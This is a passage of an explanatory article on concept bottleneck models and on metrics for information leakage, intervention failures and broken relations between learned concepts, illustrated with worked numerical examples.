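# Measuring whether learned concepts keep their intended human meaning

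## What does it mean for a learned concept to keep its meaning, and why is accuracy not enough?

A neural network turns an input, such as an X-ray image, into long lists of numbers and then turns those numbers into a prediction. The numbers have no names, so a person can't read them to find out why the network graded a knee as severely arthritic. Concept-based models are one way to address this problem. Their designers choose properties that people already have words for, called concepts, such as "bone spur" or "wing colour", and train the model to score each one as a step towards its prediction. A radiologist can then check the "bone spur" score against the image and overwrite it if it is wrong.

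This only works if the score still means "bone spur" after training. Training pushes the score to agree with human labels, but in many designs it also pushes the score towards whatever helps the final prediction. This second push can move the score away from the concept it is named after, even while the score still agrees almost perfectly with the labels. Research on such models is young and growing quickly. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than a hundred works, two of them from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

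### How a concept bottleneck model works

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard design, the concept bottleneck model (CBM), its present form. A concept encoder scores each concept from the input, and a label head makes the task prediction from those scores alone. One of the paper's models graded knee arthritis from 36,369 X-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as narrowing of the joint space. Another identified 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs using 112 yes-or-no attributes. Concept accuracy is how often the predicted concepts match their labels, and task accuracy is how often the final prediction does.

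Developers can train the two parts in three ways. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concept labels while the head learns, separately, to predict the task from the true concepts. The two meet only when the model goes into use. Sequential training starts with the same encoder but then fits the head to the encoder's own scores, errors and quirks included. Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimising

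task loss + λ × concept loss,

where a loss is a measure of error and the weight λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ shrinks towards zero the model turns into an ordinary network with no concepts, and as it grows the result approaches sequential training. Joint training is the only one of the three in which errors on the task reshape the concept scores themselves.

The joint models seemed to lose little accuracy. The joint bird model misclassified 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network, and got about 3% of its concepts wrong. The joint knee model slightly outperformed its ordinary counterpart.

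In return, people can intervene by replacing a predicted concept with a chosen value, usually the true one, and recomputing the task prediction. In an example from Knab and colleagues, a model wrongly detects a bed in a photograph of a living room, with a score of 0.8. When a user sets "bed" to 0, the prediction changes from "bedroom" to "living room". When Koh and colleagues corrected two of the ten knee concepts, the typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. They noted that such an edit concerns the model, not the patient. Correcting the "swelling" score can improve the prediction of arthritis even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

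Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use interventions to put a number on how far a model has drifted from its concepts. Their intervention score is

accuracy of a head trained on the true concepts − accuracy of the model after someone corrects all its concepts.

A score of zero means the corrected model does as well as a head trained on the true concepts. A large positive score means the model still gives wrong answers even when it receives entirely correct concepts.

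### What a concept score can look like

The head can receive a concept in several forms. A hard CBM passes on 0 or 1, and a soft CBM passes on a probability. A logit CBM passes on a logit, an unbounded number that a fixed S-shaped function would convert into a probability, with a logit of 0 corresponding to a probability of one half. Logits make training easier, but they make intervening harder because no finite logit corresponds to certainty. The usual workaround, from Koh and colleagues, is to set a "false" concept to the 5th percentile of the logits seen in training and a "true" one to the 95th.

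A concept embedding model (CEM), introduced in *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022), passes the head a vector for each concept instead of a single number. The network computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and uses both to compute a probability p that the concept is present. The head receives the blend p × present + (1 − p) × absent. A person intervenes by setting p to 1 or 0, which leaves only one of the vectors. Training includes random corrections of this kind so that the head learns to handle them. However, both vectors depend on the input, so the head can still receive different vectors for two birds with the same corrected "black wing". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe this room for meaning beyond the label as a strength, but other researchers dispute that it is one.

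Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn features without labels from people. An SAE converts a trained network's internal activations into a large set of features, then reconstructs the activations from those features. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and total feature activity, so only a few features are active for any one input. Because the features have no names at first, no one can compute concept accuracy for a feature until a person names it.

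One tool from information theory is also necessary. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces the entropy of the other:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B).

The mutual information is one bit if knowing B is enough to know how the coin fell, and zero if B is unrelated to the coin.

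### Five things that "keeping its meaning" can require

The simplest requirement is that a concept match its labels. Koh and colleagues initially reasoned that low concept error suggests the model's concepts line up with the true ones, which in turn suggests that interventions will work. After their knee experiments, however, they concluded that task and concept accuracy together are not enough to determine how well interventions will work. Later work has mostly supported this conclusion.

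A concept's score should contain all the information about that concept and nothing else. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish these two requirements, which accuracy does not. Training a concept bottleneck model (CBM) requires only the first. In the worst case, a concept's representation could encode the entire input and still satisfy the training objective, as long as the concept could be recovered from it. This extra information is called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) states that a learned concept that mixes in irrelevant factors no longer matches the meaning of its true counterpart.

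*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a learned concept carries information beyond its intended meaning. It compared knee models trained with a single concept each against a head that received the true value of that concept. A model that relied only on the named concept should do no better than this head. The head's typical errors were between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, so their single concept value must have carried considerable extra information about arthritis. Independently trained models had errors close to those of the head.

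Knab and colleagues point out that the design assumes a complete concept set, one that includes everything in the input relevant to the task. Ten clinical concepts or a hundred bird attributes are rarely complete. The missing information is still useful for the prediction, but it can reach the prediction head only through the concept scores, so training rewards encoding it in those scores.

A model can also get the relations between concepts wrong while scoring each concept well. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. A person who thinks only of the Earth's surface expects one to grow as the other shrinks. Descending below the surface shortens both, so a model that uses depth without naming it can produce two "distance" scores that rise and fall together, which is not how its user understands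 them.

A concept score should also depend on the right evidence. A score for "leg colour", for example, should depend on the part of the photograph that shows the leg. Margeloiu and colleagues used several methods that highlight the pixels to which a score is sensitive, and none of them picked out the leg. For "wing pattern", they highlighted the whole bird. The same was true of independently trained models, which suggests that keeping task information out of a concept does not make it depend on the right evidence. The researchers concede that the highlighting methods may be at fault. Huang, Lai and Yue (2025), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, tested this more directly by covering the relevant parts of a bird. Several of the affected concept scores went up. Two of the four concept predictions they display became wrong, but the model still named the species correctly.

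The remaining requirement is that the label head use each concept in keeping with its name. If "bone spur" is changed from absent to present, the predicted severity should respond as it would to a real bone spur. A good encoder cannot guarantee this. Koh and colleagues replaced the small neural network that served as their knee model's head with a simple linear one. Accuracy before intervention stayed about the same, and the concept predictions in the independent and sequential models did not change, but interventions became less effective, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

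### A worked example

A concept can pass the accuracy test perfectly and fail the others, as an invented example shows. Parisini and colleagues use cancer to motivate their study of leakage, with concepts that include tumour grade (how abnormal the cells look) and metastases (whether the disease has spread, which helps determine its stage). Let c be "high-grade tumour" and the task label y be "the cancer returns within five years". Suppose a soft CBM scores c as follows.

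| Tumour | Cancer returns (y = 1) | Cancer does not return (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| High grade (c = 1) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Low grade (c = 0) | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With the usual threshold of 0.5, every high-grade tumour counts as high grade and every low-grade tumour as low grade, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the four scores are all different, so y can also be determined from the score. Concept accuracy cannot detect this because thresholding discards that extra information.

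To put a size on the surplus, let the four kinds of patient be equally common. Grade then has no bearing on recurrence, and knowing c leaves a full bit of uncertainty about y. Knowing the score leaves none. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the soft scores give about the label beyond what the hard concepts already give:

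I(y; score | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | score, c) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

The label y, recurrence, contains only one bit of information. A head with cut-offs at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 predicts recurrence perfectly from the learned concept, even though the true grade does not help predict it. A head with a single cut-off at 0.25 is still correct for three quarters of the patients, compared with half using the true grade.

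Under joint training, this leaking encoder can have a lower total loss than a clean one. Suppose both losses are the standard one for yes-or-no predictions, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. A clean encoder that outputs exactly 0 or 1 has a concept loss of zero, but its head can predict y no better than chance, which gives a task loss of 0.69. The leaking encoder has an average concept loss of 0.31, and its head can reduce the task loss to almost nothing. The leaking model has the lower total whenever λ is below about 2.2, and Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for their bird data. A λ above that threshold removes the advantage of this particular leak, but scores of 0.99 and 0.98 could carry the same bit with a far smaller concept loss.

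These scores would badly mislead a doctor. In this model, a score of 0.6 for "high grade" means that the tumour is certainly high grade and the cancer will not return, but a doctor would read it as uncertainty about the grade. Suppose the doctor confirms from the pathology report that the grade is high and sets the score to 1. The nearest value in the head's training data is 0.9, so this accurate information changes the prediction from "will not return", which was right, to "will return".

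The intervention score depends on the mix of patients, so a zero is weaker evidence than a large value. With four equal groups, correction lowers task accuracy from 100% to 50%, but the intervention score is zero because a head trained on the true grade would also reach only 50%. In a more realistic mix, 20 of 50 high-grade patients and 5 of 50 low-grade patients relapse. A head trained on the true grade does best by predicting "no recurrence" for everyone and is right for 75 of the 100. The corrected model predicts recurrence for every high-grade patient and is right for 65, so the intervention score is 0.10.

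The same leak also distorts relations between concepts. The scores in the table follow the rule 0.1 + 0.5c + 0.3y. If the score for a second concept, unrelated to both grade and recurrence, follows the same rule, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.26, entirely because both include y. A researcher looking for a link between the two concepts would find one that exists only inside the model. And if the grade score carried information about metastases instead of recurrence, it would still contain the old evidence of spread after a doctor corrected "metastases" to "none" following a clear scan.

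### Models with equal accuracy and different behaviour

Real training runs produce such cases. In the leakage paper, Parisini and colleagues compare pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy. TabularToy is a small synthetic dataset of numerical tables, and 3dshapes consists of computer-generated images of simple solid objects.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
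|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft CBM | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logit CBM | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| 3dshapes | Soft CBM, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Soft CBM, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

On TabularToy, the logit model is very slightly ahead on both kinds of accuracy, so anyone choosing by accuracy would pick it. But its intervention score implies that it is right at most 70% of the time once all its concepts are corrected, down from 99% with its own estimates. Koh and colleagues had seen a milder version of this with birds. Connecting the head to probabilities instead of logits raised the error from 19.9% to 22.4% but made interventions work better.

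Part of the 0.301 may come from the awkwardness of correcting a logit, since any value chosen to represent "certainly true" is somewhat arbitrary. That objection doesn't apply to the 3dshapes pair, because both models are soft and a correction is a 0 or a 1. The two models differ only in how heavily training weighted the concepts. The result is also more extreme. Concept accuracy was 1.000, so correcting the concepts changed practically no yes-or-no answer. It only replaced scores on the correct side of the threshold with exact zeros and ones, yet task accuracy fell from 1.000 to 0.326 at best. The model's success must have depended on the precise values of its scores, which a person reading "present" or "absent" never sees.

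That could be because the precise values carried extra information, as in the tumour example, or because the head was never trained on exact zeros and ones and handled them badly. The intervention score does not distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the head was not using the concepts as their names suggest.

The pairs are limited evidence because the datasets are synthetic and pairs picked to match in accuracy cannot show how common the problem is. The size of the gap also varies. On dSprites, a set of simple two-dimensional shapes, the two intervention scores were 0.000 and 0.139. But one such pair is enough to refute the idea that high concept and task accuracy guarantee a usable concept, and the better 3dshapes pair is already at maximum accuracy.

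## How can extra information inside a concept be measured?

Several research groups have tried to measure the extra information in concepts directly, because an intervention score cannot show whether that information caused a failure. Most of their methods compare how well a learned concept and the true one predict something else. The methods differ mainly in whether that is the other concepts or the task label.

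### Purity: what a concept reveals about the others

*Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) proposed two scores that later work still uses. Both are based on the idea that a learned concept should predict the other concepts no better and no worse than its true label does.

To check this, they build a purity matrix. For every pair of concepts i and j, a small helper network learns to predict the true value of concept j from the learned score of concept i alone. The entry in row i and column j is the network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example with concept j above a random example without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. The diagonal entries show how well each score predicts its own concept, and the other entries show how well it predicts the others.

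True concepts also predict one another, since birds with black wings often have black tails. A second purity matrix, computed from the true labels, supplies the baseline. The oracle impurity score (OIS) is the distance between the two matrices:

OIS = (2 / k) × √(sum of the squared differences between their entries),

where k is the number of concepts. No entry can differ by more than 0.5, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

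Suppose two concepts, "striped" and "large", are independent. The baseline matrix has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, because neither concept helps predict the other. If the learned "striped" score also perfectly predicts whether the animal is large, one entry moves from 0.5 to 1. The squared differences from the baseline add up to 0.25, the square root is 0.5, and the factor 2/k is 1, so the OIS is 0.5. If the "large" score also perfectly predicts whether the animal is striped, the OIS rises to 0.71.

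The researchers tested the OIS on data where they knew which scores carried extra information. They generated 3,000 examples with five mildly correlated yes-or-no concepts and constructed two sets of concept scores by hand. In the clean set, a present concept received a random score between 0.95 and 1, and an absent concept one between 0 and 0.05. In the contaminated set, they divided each of these ranges into 16 slices and chose the slice according to which of the other four concepts were present, so that any single score revealed all five. Concept accuracy was 100% in both sets. The OIS was 4.7% for the clean scores and 22.6% for the contaminated ones. Four established scores from disentanglement research, a related field that tries to separate the independent factors behind a dataset, barely differed between the two sets. One of them, which relies on an estimate of mutual information,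 was 99.93% for both.

The result supports the OIS, but the score is oddly low. Any two of these concepts agree about 58% of the time, so helper networks that decoded the contaminated scores perfectly would have raised every off-diagonal entry by about 0.42, for an OIS of about 75%. The real networks produced less than a third of that, probably because each slice is only 0.003 wide. A low OIS can therefore mean either that the concepts are clean or that the helper networks didn't learn to decode them. Squaring also inflates the OIS by counting every random deviation as impurity, which is one reason clean concepts don't score zero.

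The OIS rises when a concept score contains either too little or too much information. For example, if the scores for two independent concepts reveal nothing about each other but predict their own labels with an AUC of only 0.75, the OIS is 0.35. The calculation also doesn't use the task label. In the tumour example, the score predicts the grade perfectly and there is no other concept to reveal, so the OIS is exactly zero, even though the score also reveals each patient's recurrence status.

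Information can also be spread thinly across many scores. The niche impurity score (NIS) measures this by excluding the learned concepts that correlate with a given true concept and testing how well the remaining ones together predict it. The resulting AUC is averaged over all concepts and over a range of cut-offs for what counts as correlated. Unlike the OIS, the NIS has no baseline from the true labels, so ordinary correlations between concepts raise it. On the hand-made data, the NIS was 66% for clean scores and 72% for completely contaminated ones, a difference of only six percentage points.

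The two scores detected real problems in trained models. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave each image in a set of simple shapes a background colour that matched its class 75% of the time. A CBM trained on these images still predicted concepts accurately on images without the coloured backgrounds, but it predicted the task label poorly, even though the concepts fully determine it. Its OIS and NIS were significantly higher than those of a model trained on the original images. The researchers suspected that the concept scores encoded the background.

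The OIS remains in use. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report that a penalty on the information between image and concepts lowers the OIS in six families of CBM trained on bird photographs. However, their figures for the ordinary soft CBM, 4.69 ± 0.43 for the OIS and 66.25 ± 2.31 for the NIS, are identical to those that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had published for the clean hand-made scores on synthetic data. Results from such different data are very unlikely to agree in all four numbers by chance, so the improvement over that baseline, to an OIS of about 2.0, is hard to trust.

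### Counting the surplus in bits

Parisini and colleagues returned to mutual information for their leakage scores and brought the task label into the comparison. Write c for a true concept, ĉ for the learned score and y for the task label. The concepts-task leakage (CTL) of one concept is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

and the CTL of a model is the average over its concepts. The subtraction removes whatever the concept legitimately reveals about the task. Dividing by H(y), the total uncertainty about the label, turns the surplus into a share of everything there is to know, so that tasks with two classes and tasks with two hundred use the same scale. The maximum replaces negative values with zero. A badly learned concept carries less information about the label than the true one, and without this step its deficit could cancel out another concept's leak in the average.

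In the tumour example, the true grade carries no information about recurrence and the learned score carries the full bit, so the CTL is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. Suppose instead that the grade equals y for 75% of patients, with half the tumours still high grade. Knowing the grade then leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about y, so I(c; y) is 0.19 bits. A score that still determines both grade and recurrence has a CTL of 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. The model still predicts recurrence perfectly, but less of the information it uses is surplus.

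Interconcept leakage (ICL) applies the same idea to pairs of learned concepts. It subtracts the information that the two true concepts share from the information that their learned scores share, normalises the result and sets negative values to zero. Suppose that a second score leaks recurrence in the same way as the tumour score, and that its true concept is unrelated to both grade and recurrence. The two scores then share one bit of information because both contain y, although the true concepts share none.

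The definition of interconcept leakage is not completely settled. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines it as information that one learned concept carries about another *true* concept, beyond what the true concepts share. The pair just described has no interconcept leakage by that definition, because neither score carries any information about the other's label. The definition that compares two learned scores also counts contamination from a common outside source, which would mislead anyone who uses the model to study how concepts relate.

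A serious leak in one concept can be hard to see in the model's average. Suppose one of the 112 bird concepts leaks one bit about the species, enough to halve the list of candidates, and the other 111 leak nothing. With 200 equally common species, H(y) is 7.6 bits, so that concept has a CTL of 0.13, but the model's average is about 0.001. A user who plans to correct individual concepts needs the CTL of each concept.

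### Estimating information from a limited sample

The invented scores take only four values, so their mutual information can be calculated from a table. A real encoder produces a different decimal number for almost every input, and nobody knows the true distribution of those numbers. Parisini and colleagues estimate the mutual information from each data point's three nearest neighbours.

The usual version for a numerical score and a yes-or-no label works as follows. Take 1,000 patients, half of whom relapse. For each patient, find the distance in score to the third-nearest patient with the same outcome, then count how many patients of either outcome lie within that distance. If the score has nothing to do with relapse, the count will be around six, three with each outcome. If the score separates the outcomes, only the three with the same outcome will be that close. The estimate for a patient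 is roughly

log₂[(1,000 × 3) / (500 × count)],

which is 0 bits for a count of six and 1 bit for a count of three. Averaging over all patients gives the estimated mutual information. (The exact formula replaces the logarithms with a closely related function that is more accurate for small counts.)

This method works well for single numbers but poorly for comparing them with vectors. Suppose a model represents "high grade" by 16 numbers, one of which separates the outcomes perfectly while the other 15 are random noise. The representation still carries one bit about recurrence. But the distance between two patients now depends mostly on the noise, so a patient's neighbours are a nearly random mix of outcomes, the count returns to about six and the estimate falls towards zero. A vector can therefore appear to leak less than a single number when it leaks just as much, so Parisini and colleagues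 do not treat estimates for scalars and vectors as comparable.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for concept models, reports a CTL of 0.05 for an ordinary CBM, 0.10 for a CEM, 0.11 for a CBM that predicts a distribution for each concept (ProbCBM) and 0.002 for an energy-based variant (ECBM). The ICL values follow the same order. If the calculation used the CEM's full vectors, the difference between its CTL and the ordinary CBM's has no clear meaning. Each model was also trained only once. A model can have a near-zero CTL even if its concepts don't explain its predictions. This is true of the ECBM, which predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts don't need to carry extra information.

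### Do the scores track failures?

Hard CBMs provide a simple test of leakage scores. Each concept prediction in a hard CBM is either 0 or 1, so any extra information must lie in its errors. If a hard concept is wrong 1% of the time, it can add at most 0.08 bits to what its label reveals about the task. A sound leakage score should therefore be close to zero for an accurate hard model. Parisini and colleagues found that CTL and ICL are close to zero for such models, but the OIS is not. This is consistent with the OIS counting ordinary errors and random variation as impurity.

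A more practical test of a leakage score is whether it predicts problems with interventions. Parisini and colleagues trained models on eight datasets and correlated each leakage score with the intervention score, which is high when a model does badly on corrected concepts. On the bird photographs (CUB), the correlation was 0.72 for CTL and 0.44 for the OIS. On the skin lesion images (HAM10K), it was 0.49 for CTL and −0.06 for the OIS. CTL was clearly the better predictor on both datasets, and the OIS did not predict intervention problems on HAM10K.

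The paper's abstract calls CTL and ICL "strongly predictive" of how models behave under interventions. That phrase fits the bird results better than the skin lesion results, where a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models. The intervention score itself may explain part of the gap, because it also rises when a label head handles exact zeros and ones badly. The correlations also don't establish that leakage damages interventions, since a training choice that causes leakage could damage them in some other way.

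The earlier scores have some use for this purpose. On images of simple shapes, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared a soft and a logit CBM of similar accuracy. Correcting randomly chosen concepts improved the soft model and damaged the logit model, which also had the higher OIS and NIS. Because there is no natural value to set a logit to when correcting it, they repeated the comparison with two logit models that differed only in the size of their label heads. The model that got worse again had the higher scores. But this evidence comes from only two pairs of models, and the correlations across eight datasets are a much harder test.

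### Three causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues used their scores to identify the training choices that produce leakage. One is weak concept supervision, the small λ that encouraged leakage in the tumour example. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and also found that leakage fell as λ grew, in a preliminary experiment with jointly trained soft CBMs on synthetic data.

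Extra information can also enter a concept when its score is a logit rather than a probability. Logits of 5 and 10 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.99995, so both mean "almost certainly present", and exchanging one for the other changes the concept loss by less than 0.01. The label head of a soft CBM receives the probabilities, which are nearly identical, but the label head of a logit CBM receives the logits and can use the difference between them. The encoder can therefore store information in the size of the logit while barely changing the concept loss. This agrees with the earlier finding by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues that logit models tend to have more impurity than soft ones.

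Leakage also arises when the label head is too simple for the task. Suppose the label is "exactly one of two concepts is present", and the four combinations are equally common. A linear head, which only thresholds a weighted sum of scores, can classify at most 75% of cases correctly from the true concepts. The encoder can remove this limit by making both scores follow the rule from the tumour example, 0.1 + 0.5c + 0.3y.

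| True concepts | Label y | Learned scores | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither present | 0 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Both present | 0 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Only the first present | 1 | 0.9 and 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Only the second present | 1 | 0.4 and 0.9 | 1.3 |

A head that predicts y = 1 whenever the sum exceeds 1.25 is now always right, and concept accuracy is 100%. But if someone replaces the scores with exact zeros and ones, the sums become 0, 2, 1 and 1, and the head is right only when neither concept is present. The head's accuracy falls from 100% to 25%, and the intervention score is 0.50. The concept set is complete here, since the two true concepts determine the label. Leakage can therefore occur even when no concepts are missing, although missing concepts are a common source of it.

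A richer head removes this incentive, but it may not be enough, because the encoder can also be too small. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues shrank either the encoder or the head of a CBM on a synthetic dataset, impurity rose, and shrinking the encoder raised it considerably more. The incentive also cannot fully explain why interventions worked less well on Koh and colleagues' knee models with a linear head, because the same effect appeared under independent training.

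### Surplus over all the true concepts together

CTL examines concepts one at a time. Makonnen and colleagues instead measure how much information the learned concepts add about the label when all the true concepts are already known. This quantity was one bit in the tumour example, which had a single concept, and here it is extended to the whole set. To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and learned concepts together. The estimate is how much lower the average prediction loss is for the second classifier than for the first.

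*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* had measured the same quantity with decision trees. The tree first splits the data using only the hard concepts. It may then split each group again on a soft score, and the drop in uncertainty about the label measures the leakage. In the tumour example, splitting the high-grade group at 0.75 and the low-grade group at 0.25 recovers the whole bit. The tree has the advantage of locating the leak, so a developer can learn that a soft score leaks only among, say, low-grade tumours and restrict it there.

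Makonnen and colleagues tested their estimate on artificial scores with 30 levels of planted leakage. The estimate mostly fell as the planted leakage fell, but how reliably it did so depended on the classifier. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, gave the steadiest results. With random forests, which also combine trees, the estimate often barely changed with the amount of leakage. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. This can happen because the two classifiers learn separately, and the one with more inputs may fit worse. The tests used only synthetic data, so the estimate's accuracy on real images is unknown.

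The choice between CTL and the Makonnen measure depends on what one wants to count as leakage. In the table above, the Makonnen measure is zero because the two true concepts together determine the label, so the scores can add no information about it. Each concept has a CTL of 1 because neither true concept alone gives any information about the label. The zero is correct in the sense that no outside information enters the model, but it does not reflect the drop in accuracy to 25% when a person corrects the concepts.

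### A test with a simple classifier

The LEAK score, which Debole and colleagues introduced in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compares how well learned concept scores and true concept values predict the label, instead of estimating information. The reasoning is that concepts with little bearing on the task should predict it badly, and if they predict it well, they must contain something else. LEAK first ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. A linear classifier then predicts the label from the weakest concept, from the weakest two, and so on up to the full set, once with learned scores and once with true values. Each prediction task is evaluated by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found. LEAK averages the F1 advantage of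 the learned scores, counting any disadvantage as zero, and rescales it so that the maximum is 1.

The drawback of using a linear classifier is that it can draw only one cut-off on the single tumour score, so it would miss part of the leak. Debole and colleagues acknowledge that information encoded non-linearly can go undetected, giving a LEAK of zero. However, the models in their study all had linear label heads, and for such models the information that a linear classifier can extract may be what matters.

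A standard CBM had a LEAK of 0.10 on birds, 0.18 on synthetic images of solid objects and 0.41 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the model predicts gender from 39 attributes. The leak on CelebA came mainly from a few concepts, especially "big lips" and "bald". LaBo, a very different model that takes its concept scores from a system trained on images and text, had almost the same LEAK on CelebA, 0.42, but with a small leak in every concept. Fixing a few concepts could therefore repair the standard model but not LaBo.

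A low LEAK does not mean that a model is good either. On birds, LaBo had a LEAK of only 0.01 but predicted poorly, with an F1 of 0.27 compared with 0.69 for the standard CBM. The study also reports a score called OIS, but computes it from the squared differences between two tables of feature importance, so its figures are not comparable with an OIS based on AUC.

Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use "leakage" in yet another sense, for irrelevant information that supports a model's decision. They propose Irrelevant Concept Contribution to quantify it, and describe this as the first metric to quantify leakage in CBMs directly. That is true at most for their own sense of the word, given the tree-based measure of 2024 and the two information-based measures from earlier in 2025. A model that relies only on relevant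 concepts could do well on this metric even if the scores for those concepts carried additional information.

### When the surplus belongs to the concept

All these measures treat the human label as the full meaning of the concept, which is often too strict. Suppose the strokes of handwritten digits come in four equally common grades of length, but people label the top two grades "long" and the other two "short". The task is to recognise the longest grade. An encoder whose score follows the four grades exactly represents only length, and a reader who sees a higher score for a longer stroke is not misled. But the CTL is 0.62, because the score determines the task label while the label "long" does not, since only half of the long strokes are in the longest grade.

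Parisini and colleagues made some of their yes-or-no concepts by applying a threshold to graded variables, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did the same for their hand-made data. In such datasets, part of the measured leakage may be just the detail that the threshold removed. Well-calibrated probabilities can cause a similar problem. If blurred X-rays are more common among very ill patients, a model that correctly reflects the uncertainty in blurred images will give them scores near 0.5, and those scores will help to predict illness.

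Conversely, a concept score can have the wrong meaning without containing any extra information. Suppose that grade and some unnamed property of the patient each equal y 75% of the time, with independent errors, and that the score labelled "high grade" actually follows the unnamed property. The score contains exactly as much information about recurrence as the true grade does, 0.19 bits, so its CTL is zero even though it measures a different property. Concept accuracy reveals the error, because the score matches the grade for only 63% of patients. A CTL reported without concept accuracy can therefore be seriously misread.

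The table compares the invented cases. Its last column shows how much information the learned concepts add about the label once the true concepts are known.

| Case | Concept accuracy | OIS | CTL | Added information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour score also reveals recurrence | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two scores compensate for a linear head | 100% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Score follows finer grades of length | 100% | 0 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
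| Score follows a different property | 63% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.14 |

None of the measures in the table separates the harmless case, length, from the harmful ones. CTL and the added information both register the finer grades of length as a leak. The OIS is zero for length, but it is also zero for the tumour score.

Better labels could show whether the surplus in a given concept's score is finer detail about that concept or other information. If someone grades a sample of the strokes on the four-step scale and recomputes the CTL with those grades as the true concept, the surplus for length disappears. Grading the tumours more finely would not reduce the surplus in the tumour score, because recurrence is not a finer degree of grade. Even the harmless surplus can cause errors when a user corrects a score. Correcting "long" to 1 may make the head predict the longest grade, which is wrong for half of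 all long strokes. This happens because the yes-or-no correction is too coarse for the head, even though the score has kept its meaning.

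## Do the learned concepts keep their relations to one another?

Part of knowing what "near the North Pole" means is knowing that such a place is far from the South Pole. If a model scores places on the Earth's surface for both concepts, and its "near the North Pole" score rises with its "near the South Pole" score, at least one of the scores doesn't have its intended meaning. Interconcept leakage detects only some of these failures, because it measures added shared information and doesn't count relations that have weakened or reversed.

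### Comparing two covariance matrices

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues proposed a score for such failures in their 2026 paper on concept frustration. It relies on covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be above their averages together and negative when one tends to be above while the other is below. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. A covariance matrix lists these values for every pair of concepts, with the variances on the diagonal. The semantic fidelity score is

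β = ‖Cov(learned) − Cov(true)‖ / ‖Cov(true)‖,

where the bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

Suppose two concepts each have a variance of 1, their true covariance is −0.5, and the learned scores have the right variances but a covariance of +0.1. The two covariance matrices differ by 0.6 in two entries, so the numerator of β is √(2 × 0.6²) ≈ 0.85. The denominator is √(1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 1.58, so β is about 0.54.

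A lower β is better, despite the word "fidelity", and zero means the two matrices are identical. A model whose scores never change has a covariance matrix of zeros and a β of exactly 1, but β has no upper limit. In a large set of concepts, one broken relation barely raises β. If the same change affected one pair among 112 otherwise unrelated concepts, β would be only 0.08.

β can distinguish between models that have the same average error on each concept. Suppose that both scores in the example contain random errors with a variance of 0.2. If the two errors are independent, the covariance stays at −0.5, the variances grow to 1.2 and β is 0.18. If both scores contain the same error, perhaps because both have absorbed the same unnamed property, the covariance also moves, to −0.3, and β is 0.25. The mean squared error is 0.2 per concept in both cases, but the second model does more damage to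 the relation.

### Hidden concepts that reinforce or oppose a relation

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues generated data in which they controlled every relation, to see when relations break down. They drew 50 numerical concepts from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, gave the model labels for 10, 20, 30 or 40 of them and hid the rest. Weighted sums of all 50 concepts, plus a little noise, produced 64 numbers to represent a network's activations. The yes-or-no task label depended on whether another weighted sum was above zero. They also controlled how much the task depended on hidden rather than known concepts.

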